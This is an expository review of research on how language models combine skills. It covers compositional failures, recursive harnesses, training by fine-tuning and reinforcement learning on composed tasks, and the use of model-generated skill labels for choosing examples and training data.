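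Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to remove the difficulty of the individual steps. They divided 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps and tested six open models on each step alone. They then gave the models the whole problem, along with the steps and their answers. On 33–48% of problems, depending on the model, the model had solved every step alone but still failed the whole problem. Excluding suspected grading errors lowered this to 24–37%. These shares would be lower on ordinary problems, because the study selected problems that a Qwen model failed as a whole but could solve in parts. The researchers also withheld the final step, which combines the earlier results, because its answer would give away the solution. The failures may therefore reflect one hard, untested step instead of a general weakness in combining.

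Weaker models fall far below the product baseline. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), agents worked on web pages built from familiar components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 97% to 46% and Qwen3-8B's from 85% to 19%. The product baseline, which assumes independent errors, would be about 92% and 65%. Larger pages are also harder to read, so the difficulty of combining skills may not account for all of the difference. *AgentCoMa* (2025) paired one commonsense step with one math step and found an average gap of 29% between performance on the separate steps and on the combined task. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others. According to *h1* (2025), long chains may need additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, that single-step problems don't exercise.

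### Moving the combining into software

If a model struggles when everything is in one prompt, the harness can divide the work. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied this approach in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026). An ordinary harness adds every step to one growing record, which the model must reread before each action. Their Recursive Language Model instead keeps the input outside the prompt. The main model writes a program that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh language model call and combines the results. Each call can then handle something familiar even if the task as a whole is new.

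Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Inside the recursive harness, the model improved on both the short and long versions. Without a harness, it improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. Some strategies also carried over between subjects where the task could be divided in the same way, such as from matching writing styles to matching mathematics problems. In a more conventional harness, the model learned shortcuts, such as reading a fixed part of the data, that failed on longer inputs.

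Another of their experiments tests combining almost directly. They trained a 27-billion-weight model, RLM-27B, to use the harness and picked 87 tasks on which it averaged 97.5%. They chained random sets of four, so each correct answer unlocked the next task. The product baseline is about 90% (0.975⁴), but RLM-27B completed only 55.2% of the chains. After further training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. The tasks were the same, so the gain seems to come from how the model organised the work.

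The baseline is only approximate, because Zhang and colleagues picked tasks that RLM-27B did well on, which may inflate its single-task score, and allowed two attempts at each task in the chain. The original model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 57.7% on the same tasks and completed 19.3% of the chains, more than the 11% predicted by multiplying its single-task success rates. But task selection alone would explain RLM-27B's shortfall only if its true single-task success rate were about 86%, and the second attempts should have helped it complete chains too.

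Dividing the work did not always help. RLM-27B's score on the chains fell to 47.2% when it received a hint to pass on the remaining tasks but no extra training. Qwen3.8-27B, which could not solve the single tasks reliably, completed 9.9% of the chains after the extra training, about half as many as before.

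## Training models to combine skills

Training can raise a model's scores on combined tasks, as it did for RLM-27B, but it might only make each step more reliable without teaching the model to combine skills. To separate these two effects, several teams have trained some copies of a model on single skills and others on combinations, then compared them.

### Learning from examples

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Haoyu Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on answers to Skill-Mix questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. Of these, 4,077 used one skill, 6,277 used two and 3,603 used three.

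The pairs and triples drew only on the 53 literary and rhetorical skills in Skill-Mix. The researchers held out the other 48, such as logic and common sense, for testing. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills because the researchers wanted the models to know each one. The models therefore saw the held-out skills during fine-tuning, but never in combination.

The table gives the share of questions on held-out skills for which LLaMA-2-13B earned full marks. The last column roughly estimates what the k = 3 score would be if combining skills added no difficulty. The estimate starts from the k = 1 score, assumes errors are independent, and corrects for counting the best of three answers.

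| Fine-tuning texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Estimate for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 32% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 58% |
| One to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 63% |

Training on single-skill texts nearly doubled the model's score for single skills but hardly changed its score for three. Adding texts that combined two or three skills then raised the score for three skills (k = 3) to 37%, while the score for one (k = 1) rose only from 87% to 96%. Most of the gain at k = 3 must therefore come from combining skills better, though the model still fell well short of the estimate. Mistral-7B's k = 3 score rose in a similar way (8%, 20%, 37% and 49%), but the single-skill texts helped it more.

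The amount of data does not explain the effect of the triples. On questions drawn from all 101 skills, LLaMA-2-13B scored 30% at k = 3 after training on 8,000 texts that included triples, but only 17% after training on 10,354 texts without them. Both models also improved at k = 4, although no training text combined four skills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. The models may also have learned something about revision, because each training example included GPT-4's first answer, the prompt to improve it and the second answer.

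### Rewarding correct combinations

LLaMA-2-13B learned from a stronger model's answers. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can instead learn to combine skills from its own attempts, when the only feedback is whether the final answer is correct. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 string functions with uninformative names such as func_16, which removes repeated adjacent letters.

The model first solved problems with one function while the function's code was in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on some of the functions, giving it only their names, and tested it on combinations of the others.

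Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model had no trouble combining functions, it should have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, and almost no chains of three. After reinforcement learning on pairs, accuracy on pairs reached 64%. Accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had practised only pairs. Kong and colleagues later extended the task with ten routing mechanisms and also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on chains of different lengths.

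Before practicing with pairs, the model usually ignored all but one of the functions or misread the order in which they applied. Afterwards it no longer ignored any, and most of its remaining errors were in working out a single function.

Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player might have to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (one solution is 95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions, it solved about 20%, or 35% if the training included pairs of functions. None of this reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model that had the same string training but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

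### Why copying correct answers can fall short

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts many problems and the researchers fine-tune it only on its correct attempts. The model scored only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Next-token training can teach a model to combine skills, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. But their examples came from a stronger model, and a model's own correct answers may contain bad reasoning.

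Abdulsalam and colleagues could measure how much bad reasoning gets copied. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols, with rules such as replacing dff with b. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time takes too long on the harder problems, so the model needs shortcuts that combine rules. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, it can go from bae to a in one step. The researchers knew every rule, so they could tell valid shortcuts from invalid ones. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so it did not distinguish between the two.

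Under reinforcement learning, the model first became better at single rules. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single rules by about 12,500. The model reused many of these shortcuts on later problems. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The difference between rejection fine-tuning and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, comes from how they treat failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and nine of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the successful attempts, including the one with the shortcut. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in 75% of failures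 but only 25% of successes.

But copied errors can't be the whole explanation. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Yu He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions generated by a program. The model did well on problems of the lengths in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning worked better.

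### Practising steps or whole tasks

The main experiment by Yu He and colleagues compared practice on atomic tasks with practice on composed tasks. The tasks involved data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. An atomic task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, for a final answer of [2, 5, 4, 3].

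They distinguish three ways in which the steps of a task can depend on one another:

- In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one skill, such as insertion, and each step starts from the previous result.
- In a multi-skill chain, it also has to switch between skills, such as insertion and deletion.
- In a branch-merge graph, it works out several results separately and combines them later. For example, it may summarise each half of a list, then use both summaries to describe the whole.

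The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. Atomic practice usually improved performance on atomic tasks, but it helped only slightly on single-skill chains and gave little or no benefit on multi-skill chains. On branch-merge tasks, the model remained almost perfect at the separate steps, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero as they grew longer. Composed practice improved performance on whole tasks of all three kinds, though accuracy on long branch-merge tasks still dropped steeply. On atomic tasks, composed practice matched or nearly matched atomic practice. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains.

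Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps, but each composed problem required several operations, so composed practice gave the model more repetitions of each skill. The extra repetition may explain part of composed practice's advantage on chains, but it is a poor explanation for the branch-merge results, because the model had almost nothing left to learn about the separate operations.

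A simple inequality shows why success at single steps guarantees so little:

failure rate on composed tasks ≤ C × error rate on atomic tasks

The factor C depends on how well the atomic practice covers the intermediate states in composed tasks. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of a state's average number of visits per composed task to its share of the atomic practice. For chains of 20 steps, C is at least 20, and it reaches that minimum when the practice covers every state in proportion to how often chains visit it. Because errors accumulate, a 1% error rate on single steps could then cause up to 20% of chains to fail.

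Unfamiliar states make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that every chain passes once through a state that makes up only 1% of the atomic practice, such as an unusual list left behind by a deletion. C is then at least 100, and a model that always fails in that state, and nowhere else, scores 99% on atomic tasks but completes no chains. When tasks branch, the model must also choose which branch to work on next. Atomic practice cannot cover this choice, so even perfect atomic accuracy doesn't show how well the model will choose.

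Errors do not accumulate in the other direction, from composed tasks to atomic ones, because the first step of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90% of composed tasks gets at most 10% of first steps wrong. A model that does well on composed tasks must therefore also do well on atomic tasks, at least from starting states like those of composed tasks.

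Yu He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small trial with requests that needed one or several calls to software tools. The trial is less informative about chains, because the composed requests needed only parallel calls, which do not use one another's results.

### Which combinations come first

Tasks with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora studied this with Countdown because every solution can be drawn as a tree. With four numbers, (A + B) ÷ (C − D) is a balanced tree because each side of the division has two numbers, while (A × B − C) ÷ D is left-heavy and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) is right-heavy.

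Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers learned balanced trees first and had the most trouble with right-heavy ones. When the last operation in an answer was division, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, was correct 88% of the time for balanced trees, 77% for left-heavy trees and 61% for right-heavy trees. For the model with seven billion weights, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. A model writes from left to right, so in a right-heavy solution it has to commit to "A ÷" before writing the hard part. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning, which suggests that the arithmetic alone does not determine the order.

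Balanced trees also branch and merge, the structure that Yu He and colleagues found hardest. Task size probably explains the difference. A balanced tree with four numbers has only two intermediate results to track, while a summary of a 30-item list has many.

The models could also build trees they had never practised. The researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from training, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use them. It solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

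Mathematical proofs provide weaker evidence. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B writes proofs that a computer can check. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its fine-tuning data but only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they could not confirm that this stage caused the drop.

### Composed mathematics problems

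*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied composed practice to ordinary mathematics to keep models from running out of useful exercises. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between its right and wrong attempts at a problem, so it learns nothing when all its attempts are right or all are wrong. As Qwen3-4B trained on 12,000 problems, the share it solved on every attempt rose to about 75%.

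Their remedy was to link easy problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer, 7, becomes X. In the second problem, they replace the number 1 with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model must solve the first problem to find the value of Y it needs for the second.

They then tested models on chains of three problems. Some models had trained on the original problems and others on linked pairs, but none had trained on chains of three.

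| Model | Trained on original problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the tests linked problems in the same way as the training pairs. But linked pairs also helped on standard tests that don't link problems. With equal amounts of training data, Qwen3-4B averaged 30.3% across six tests of mathematics and general knowledge after training on linked pairs, compared with 28.1% after training on the original problems. Putting the same pairs in one prompt without linking them lowered the average to 24.8%, and linking them but supplying the first answer gave 28.0%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having to find the intermediate result and use it.

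Training on longer chains was not always better. A model trained on chains of three from the start scored 29.8%. A model that moved from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three scored 36.4%, though it also used more data and trained for longer.

### New skills or more likely ones

Improvement on combined tasks does not show whether reinforcement learning creates skills. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, where k counts attempts, not skills. Trained models do much better than their starting models with one attempt, but the gap narrows as the number of attempts grows. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts before training and half the time afterwards, one can reasonably say that training only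 amplified an existing ability.

Yuan and colleagues found the same narrowing of the trained model's lead on string problems with one or two functions, which their starting model could often solve given enough attempts. On harder problems, the lead grew with more attempts, and for chains of five functions it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They suspect that earlier studies missed such gains by testing models on problems the starting models could already solve, which left little to learn.

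Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama-3.1 had probably seen a lot of computer code with nested functions, so practice with pairs may have revived a skill it had already learned. They avoided this problem in their own study by creating all the text their model learned from. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

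The result still depended on the earlier training. Shortcuts emerged reliably only if the text used in that training often had contractions, the steps that shrink a string, directly after one another. When contractions were about as common but less often consecutive, shortcuts did not emerge reliably. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new procedures from weak components.

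Qwen3-4B was also tested on simplifying logical circuits that were too long to handle one step at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 of these circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned that "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" reduces to X, a shortcut that no training problem required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

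*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the sceptics. The researchers gave models, including Qwen3-8B, examples of coloured grids before and after a change. The models had to write a program that made the change, using basic operations from a set of 119. The researchers removed problems that a single operation could solve. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that problem without combining operations.

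Before fine-tuning, the model solved none of the two-step problems in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning on 250 examples that truly needed two steps raised the share solved to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning added only 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. When reinforcement learning started from a model fine-tuned only on one-step programs, it produced no successful combinations.

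These findings conflict less than they seem to, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds and can be rewarded. Yuan and colleagues' starting model sometimes solved pairs by luck or habit, but Ma and Anand's apparently never did. *Select and Improve* (2026) fits this explanation. It found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and achieved nothing if it had not. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but they rewarded pairs, which a model with no practice at combining skills is more likely to solve by chance than chains of three to five.

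The distinction between new and amplified skills may also be less sharp than pass@k makes it look. Any model that gives every answer some probability will eventually solve every problem, so a skill can only be "new" in the sense that the model couldn't previously show it within some number of attempts. Making a model's rare successes at composing two functions more frequent can also enable it, in practice, to compose five for the first time. In the Countdown study, the starting model could write the held-out patterns but rarely used them on the right puzzles. Park and colleagues consider pass@k too coarse to describe such changes.

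### Whether combining needs practice of its own

Most of the evidence suggests that it does. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a failure in mathematics similar to those in the experiments with texts, strings and data structures. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a solution required two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of composed problems in training.

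Models can also practise combining skills on ordinary problems. Xu and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on linked pairs. If errors were independent, better accuracy on each problem would explain only about four or five of the 6.6 points, so the model probably became slightly better at combining too. Ordinary mathematics problems already take several steps, which makes them much less atomic than a string function.

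Studies disagree more about whether training on short combinations helps with longer ones. Yuan and colleagues found that training on pairs of functions was enough to improve performance on chains of five. Ma and Anand found that each length needed its own examples. Adding 250 three-step examples to the fine-tuning data raised success on three-step programs from 1.0% to 9.2%, and on two-step programs from 20.4% to 24.4%, but four-step programs reached only 3.0%. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues' string problems state which functions to apply and in what order, while Ma and Anand's grid problems require the model to find the operations itself. With 119 operations, there are up to 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, so each extra step makes the search much harder.

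Training a model to combine skills also can't give it a skill it lacks. Yu He and colleagues found that their model trained on composed tasks improved only modestly on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as handling data in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure.

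## Asking a model to name the skills a problem needs

In most experiments on combining skills, people chose and named the skills. Didolkar and colleagues instead had GPT-4 list mathematical skills, then tested whether the list helped models solve new problems. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and two collections of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems sorted into seven topics, such as algebra and geometry.

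### From 5,000 labels to 117

GPT-4 first gave each training problem, which comes with a solution, a single skill label and a reason. The prompt specified "very descriptive" names. In one problem, a triangle's area and perimeter are the same number, and the task is to find the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it. A triangle's area is half its perimeter times this radius, so the answer is 2. GPT-4 labelled the problem "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation".

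This label is accurate, but few other problems would share it. GPT-4 produced about 5,000 labels for the 7,500 training problems in MATH and about 500 for the 7,000 in GSM8K. Didolkar and colleagues therefore asked it to group similar labels under broader names, which left 117 labels for MATH and 22 for GSM8K. GPT-4 then relabelled every training problem from the shorter list, giving the circle problem the label "understanding_of_triangles". The researchers stored the problems and their solutions under the new labels.

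To solve a new problem, a model first picks the most relevant label from the list. It then receives randomly chosen solved problems with that label as in-context examples. A model with a new triangle problem might see the solution to the circle problem. For "Compute sin 210°", the examples included sin 510° and tan(−3645°). Standard prompting instead uses the same examples for every problem. A poster by Didolkar and colleagues shows three of these fixed examples, including one about a scale drawing of a park.

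GPT-4 grouped the labels separately within each of MATH's seven topics, so the 117 labels subdivide categories that people had already made. Some labels overlap, such as "polynomial_skills", which appears under both algebra and intermediate algebra. Some problems also have the wrong label. One labelled "calculus" gives tan α and tan β and asks for tan(α − β), which requires a trigonometric identity but no calculus.

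### How much the labels add

The table shows GPT-4's scores on MATH with eight examples in the prompt.

| How the examples were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard examples | 42.2% |
| Examples with long, complex solutions | 50.3% |
| Matched by topic | 50.3% |
| Matched by GPT-3.5's skill labels | 51.9% |
| Matched by GPT-4's skill labels | 53.9% |

Skill-matched examples beat the standard ones by almost 12 points, but most of that gain doesn't depend on naming skills. Matching by topic, which uses only the categories that came with MATH, already gives 50.3%, and so does choosing examples for the length of their solutions. The skill labels can account for only the rise from 50.3% to 53.9%. MATH has about 5,000 test problems, so chance should rarely produce a difference of more than about 2 points. The gain appeared in all seven topics, from 2.3 points in geometry to 5.2 in algebra.

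The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. GPT-4 scored 94.3% with skill-matched examples and 92.9% with random ones. The gain of 1.4 points is about 19 of the roughly 1,300 test problems, and the margin of error is about 1.9 points, treating the two runs as independent. Both runs used the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might narrow the margin, but we can't rule out chance from the totals alone. Skill-matched examples did better on 11 of 18 skills, but if either kind of example were equally likely to do better on each skill, a result at least that favorable would occur about a quarter of the time.

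Didolkar and colleagues also had GPT-4 solve 500 MATH problems by writing short programs. Replacing three of the four standard examples with skill-matched ones raised its score from 52.0% to 59.3%. This experiment had no topic-matched comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

### Missing controls

Even the 3.6-point gain on MATH may not depend on skills as such. There are 117 skill labels and only seven topics, so any sensible way of dividing the problems more finely might have helped. A fair test would be to replace the skill labels with 117 headings from a textbook's table of contents.

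Skill-matched examples may also help because their wording resembles the problem's. Sin 510° is a useful example for sin 210° partly because the two problems are almost identical, and an ordinary text search might have found it without naming any skill. Didolkar and colleagues compared skill matching with a search for similar problems only once, on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 scored 82.0% with skill-matched examples and 76.8% with Retrieval-RSD, which represents each problem as a list of numbers and picks the examples whose numbers are most similar. They didn't report GPT-3.5's score with standard or random examples, so it's unclear whether the skill labels raised the score or Retrieval-RSD lowered it.

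The more important comparison would use GPT-4 on MATH, where the labels had their clearest effect. It would have been practical, since *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) used several text-matching methods as baselines on MATH. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) compared selection by skill with selection by text similarity on the same dataset, but for choosing training data.

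Later results also suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion weights, using skill labels from GPT-4o-mini. On MATH, each model's score with skill-matched examples was within half a point of its score with a fixed set. On GSM8K, the smallest model's score fell from 26.8% with the fixed set to 13.4% with skill-matched examples.

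On MATH, losses on easy problems seem to have cancelled out gains on difficult ones. Skill-matched examples raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on difficult problems from 21.9% with random examples to 31.2%, but lowered its score on easy problems from 80.1% to 71.8%. In one case, a model given the fixed examples found the answer by trying small numbers. Skill-matched examples about solving equations led it to attempt the equations instead, and it failed.

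### One label per problem

Didolkar and colleagues gave each problem one label for simplicity, and they acknowledge that many problems need several skills. One of their examples asks how many diagonals a hexagon has. GPT-4 labeled it "counting and number theory", which leaves out the geometry. It counted sensibly but assumed that each corner has four diagonals instead of three, so it answered 12 instead of 9. With topic-matched examples, it got the problem right.

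A model that has only one of two skills a problem needs can be much less likely to solve it. *SkillEval* (2026) uses a model's answers to thousands of questions to estimate which skills it has. One question, about people trading books, requires tracking both the order of events and who holds what. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22–33% for models with only one.

A longer list of labels would not fully solve this, because skills can also substitute for one another. Another question in *SkillEval* involved word limits and dialogue in Urdu. Models that were good with word limits but not with Urdu succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 12% for models that had neither skill. A list of two labels would not show that the earlier question needs both of its skills while this one needs only one. The small models in *AdaptMI* had up to five labels per problem and still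 gained nothing on average.

### Knowledge of problems or of oneself

Didolkar and colleagues take the list as evidence that GPT-4 has metacognitive knowledge of its own skills. But GPT-4 labelled questions rather than its own solutions, and the experiments compared its choice of label with its score, not the steps it took. A teacher can say that a problem needs Pythagoras's theorem without knowing how a particular student will solve it. The results fit a more modest claim, that GPT-4 can identify the skills that mathematical problems require.

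In their lecture slides *LLM Metacognition*, Chen and Arora (2024) note Flavell's view that metacognitive knowledge differs from other knowledge only in what it is about. The skill labels that models produce seem to be about mathematics rather than the models' own thinking. The slides include a problem about a company that charges $3.25 per foot for 350 feet of fencing and $15.75 an hour for six hours of work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from different companies, each listed five skills for it, and both lists included addition, multiplication, unit rates and working out a cost. Common mathematical vocabulary explains this overlap more easily than each model's insight into its own network.

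GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, which scored 28.4% on MATH with examples matched by those labels and 26.1% with examples matched by topic. There would be little reason to expect this if the labels described processes peculiar to GPT-4. Chen and Arora also say that one model's skill names are meaningful to another, even a much smaller one. The Mixtral experiment can't confirm that, because GPT-4 had labelled the test problems as well and Mixtral only had to learn from the examples.

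Labels from stronger models work better, which might suggest that self-knowledge grows with ability. Llama-2-70B could not produce sensible labels, and Mixtral could label problems but put every label into one group when asked to sort them. GPT-4 scored 2 points higher on MATH with its own labels than with GPT-3.5's, a difference at the edge of the margin of error that may arise because its own labels suit the way it works.

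But GPT-4 may simply have learned more mathematics. One problem is to count the ways ten senators can sit around a table if each sits next to two members of the other party. GPT-3.5 labelled it "counting_and_probability", and GPT-4 labelled it "circular_permutation_combinatorics", which is more informative for any solver. A fairer test would have GPT-3.5 solve the problems with each set of labels. If GPT-3.5 did better with its own labels, even though GPT-4's describe the problems better, that would be some evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outside observers lack.

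### Comparing labels with teachers' and with each other

Education researchers call skills of this kind knowledge components, and some have compared models' lists with those of experts. In *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025), two people who had taught Java rated a model's labels and human-written labels for 50 programming exercises. They judged that 93.2% of the model's labels and 92.5% of the human-written ones fitted the exercise. In 96% of cases, they thought the model's labels covered the necessary skills at least as well as the human-written ones.

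Labels that look right to teachers may be less useful for predicting how students perform. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025) tested this with 646 multiple-choice questions. A model's labels predicted students' results significantly worse than labels designed by experts. The model often gave slightly different labels to questions that a teacher would put under one label, much as GPT-4 did before it grouped its labels. Merging similar labels helped, but the best merged list still had 428 labels and predicted slightly worse than the experts' 101.

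Different models also sometimes label the same problem differently. In *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the same 74 exam questions into a few types of reasoning. Their labels matched on 50 questions, for a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels mostly matched on which questions called for eliminating wrong answers, but often differed on whether a question required applying a principle, applying a formula or integrating two concepts. One question can fit all three descriptions, depending on which step one emphasises, so there may be no single correct label.

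### Comparing labels with the solving process

Labeling the steps of a solution instead of the problem is one way to get closer to what a model does. For *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), GPT-4o wrote solutions in which each step used one skill and named that skill at several levels of detail. This produced more skills per problem than asking for a list directly. *DRP* (2025) applies the idea to solutions that a reasoning model has already written. A second model divides each solution into steps and labels them. For example, it labels "Natalia sold 48 clips in April" as "Reading given quantity", a skill that someone listing the skills for the whole problem would probably not think to include.

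Written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, so other researchers have looked at activity inside the network. For *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) gave 3,800 problems to each of eight open models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They ran every solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded how active each part of the network was, along with a measure of its influence on the model's predictions. An algorithm then grouped solutions with similar activity.

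When the researchers grouped solutions by internal activity, only 37% of the groups consisted mainly of problems from one human-assigned category, compared with 82% when they grouped solutions by wording. For competition problems grouped by internal activity, the figure was 1 group in 86. The solutions in these groups seemed to share an approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, found a specific common approach in 82% and 77% of the groups, compared with 6% and 11% of random mixtures.

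Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve the same problems in different ways. In every model, at least 60% of the problems then fell into more than one group, while rewording a problem usually left it in the same group. These results are not directly comparable, because the 60% figure counts a problem if any two of its prompts end up in different groups. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording changed the group 28% of the time. If these changes were independent, two or three reworded prompts would be enough for 40–63% of problems to fall into more than one group, not far below the 64% that did so with different approaches. The evidence is much clearer for Ministral-8B, where the figure was 94% with different approaches and would be about 30–45% with rewording alone.

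The study used 19 broad categories from the original collections, which are less detailed than GPT-4's list. Still, a label like "understanding_of_triangles" names a subject, not an approach. The label would be correct whether a model solved the circle problem with the general formula or noticed that a triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10 has an area and a perimeter of 24 and worked out the radius for that one case.

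Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tried to derive a list of skills from a model's activity instead of asking the model for one. They recorded the average activity in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B across 50,000 mathematics solutions and found the directions in which it varied most. GPT-5 then described the solutions at each end of every direction. In Llama, the main direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects, such as graphs. In Qwen, it ran from symbolic calculus to proofs about winning strategies in games. If models organise mathematics differently, no single list of skills can describe how they all work internally, even if the list is useful for every model. But these directions show only where activity varies most, and a model may not divide its skills along them.

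The directions were useful for choosing training data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.8% on 500 MATH problems after training on solutions from one end of a direction, compared with 50.0% after training on a random selection. Text similarity doesn't seem to explain such gains. When Kang and colleagues grouped the solutions by text similarity and trained Llama3-8B on each group, no group beat random selection by as much as one point on average. The advantage over named skills was much smaller, at less than 2 points. Qwen scored 59.0% after training on data from *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* that a model had written to practise named skills. The two training sets also contained different solutions, so this difference doesn't establish which description of skills is better.

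## Using named skills to find weaknesses and make new problems

A list of skill names can be useful even if it doesn't match how a model works internally. A tutor who notices that a student keeps making mistakes with equations can set more equations without knowing how the student's brain works. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* applies this idea to three small language models, with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher. The small models had already trained on so much mathematics that ordinary fine-tuning on MATH, a collection of competition problems, barely improved them.

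### Training on a student's gaps

First, the student attempts problems from a set of 1,000. A separate model scores each step of its solutions without needing the correct answers, and flags a problem if the last step's score, the average score or any single step's score is too low. The teacher then reads the student's solutions to 500 flagged problems and, for each, picks two or three missing skills from the list that GPT-4 made for MATH. Counting how often each skill is picked gives a profile of the student's gaps.

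The researchers use the profile to build a training set in one of two ways. They can select existing problems that need the missing skills, with the most problems for the skills most often missing. Or the teacher can write new problems, using three existing ones as examples. The teacher solves each new problem three times, and the researchers keep the problem only if at least two answers agree.

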